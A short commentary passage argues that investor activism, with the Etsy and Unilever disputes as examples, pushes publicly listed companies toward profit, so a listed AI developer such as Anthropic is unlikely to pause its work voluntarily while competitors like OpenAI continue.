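Some activists push companies toward safety or other social goals, and others push them toward profit. The hedge fund that targeted Etsy in 2017 wanted lower costs, and an activist investor joined the dispute at Unilever because the Ben & Jerry's directors had hurt the share price. A developer that went public to raise money will hear from many more investors like these than from safety campaigners.

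The stock market probably makes a company less likely to slow down on its own. A stockholder who bought Anthropic's shares at $83 has a reason to want honest test results, but almost no reason to want the company to stop for a year while OpenAI continues.
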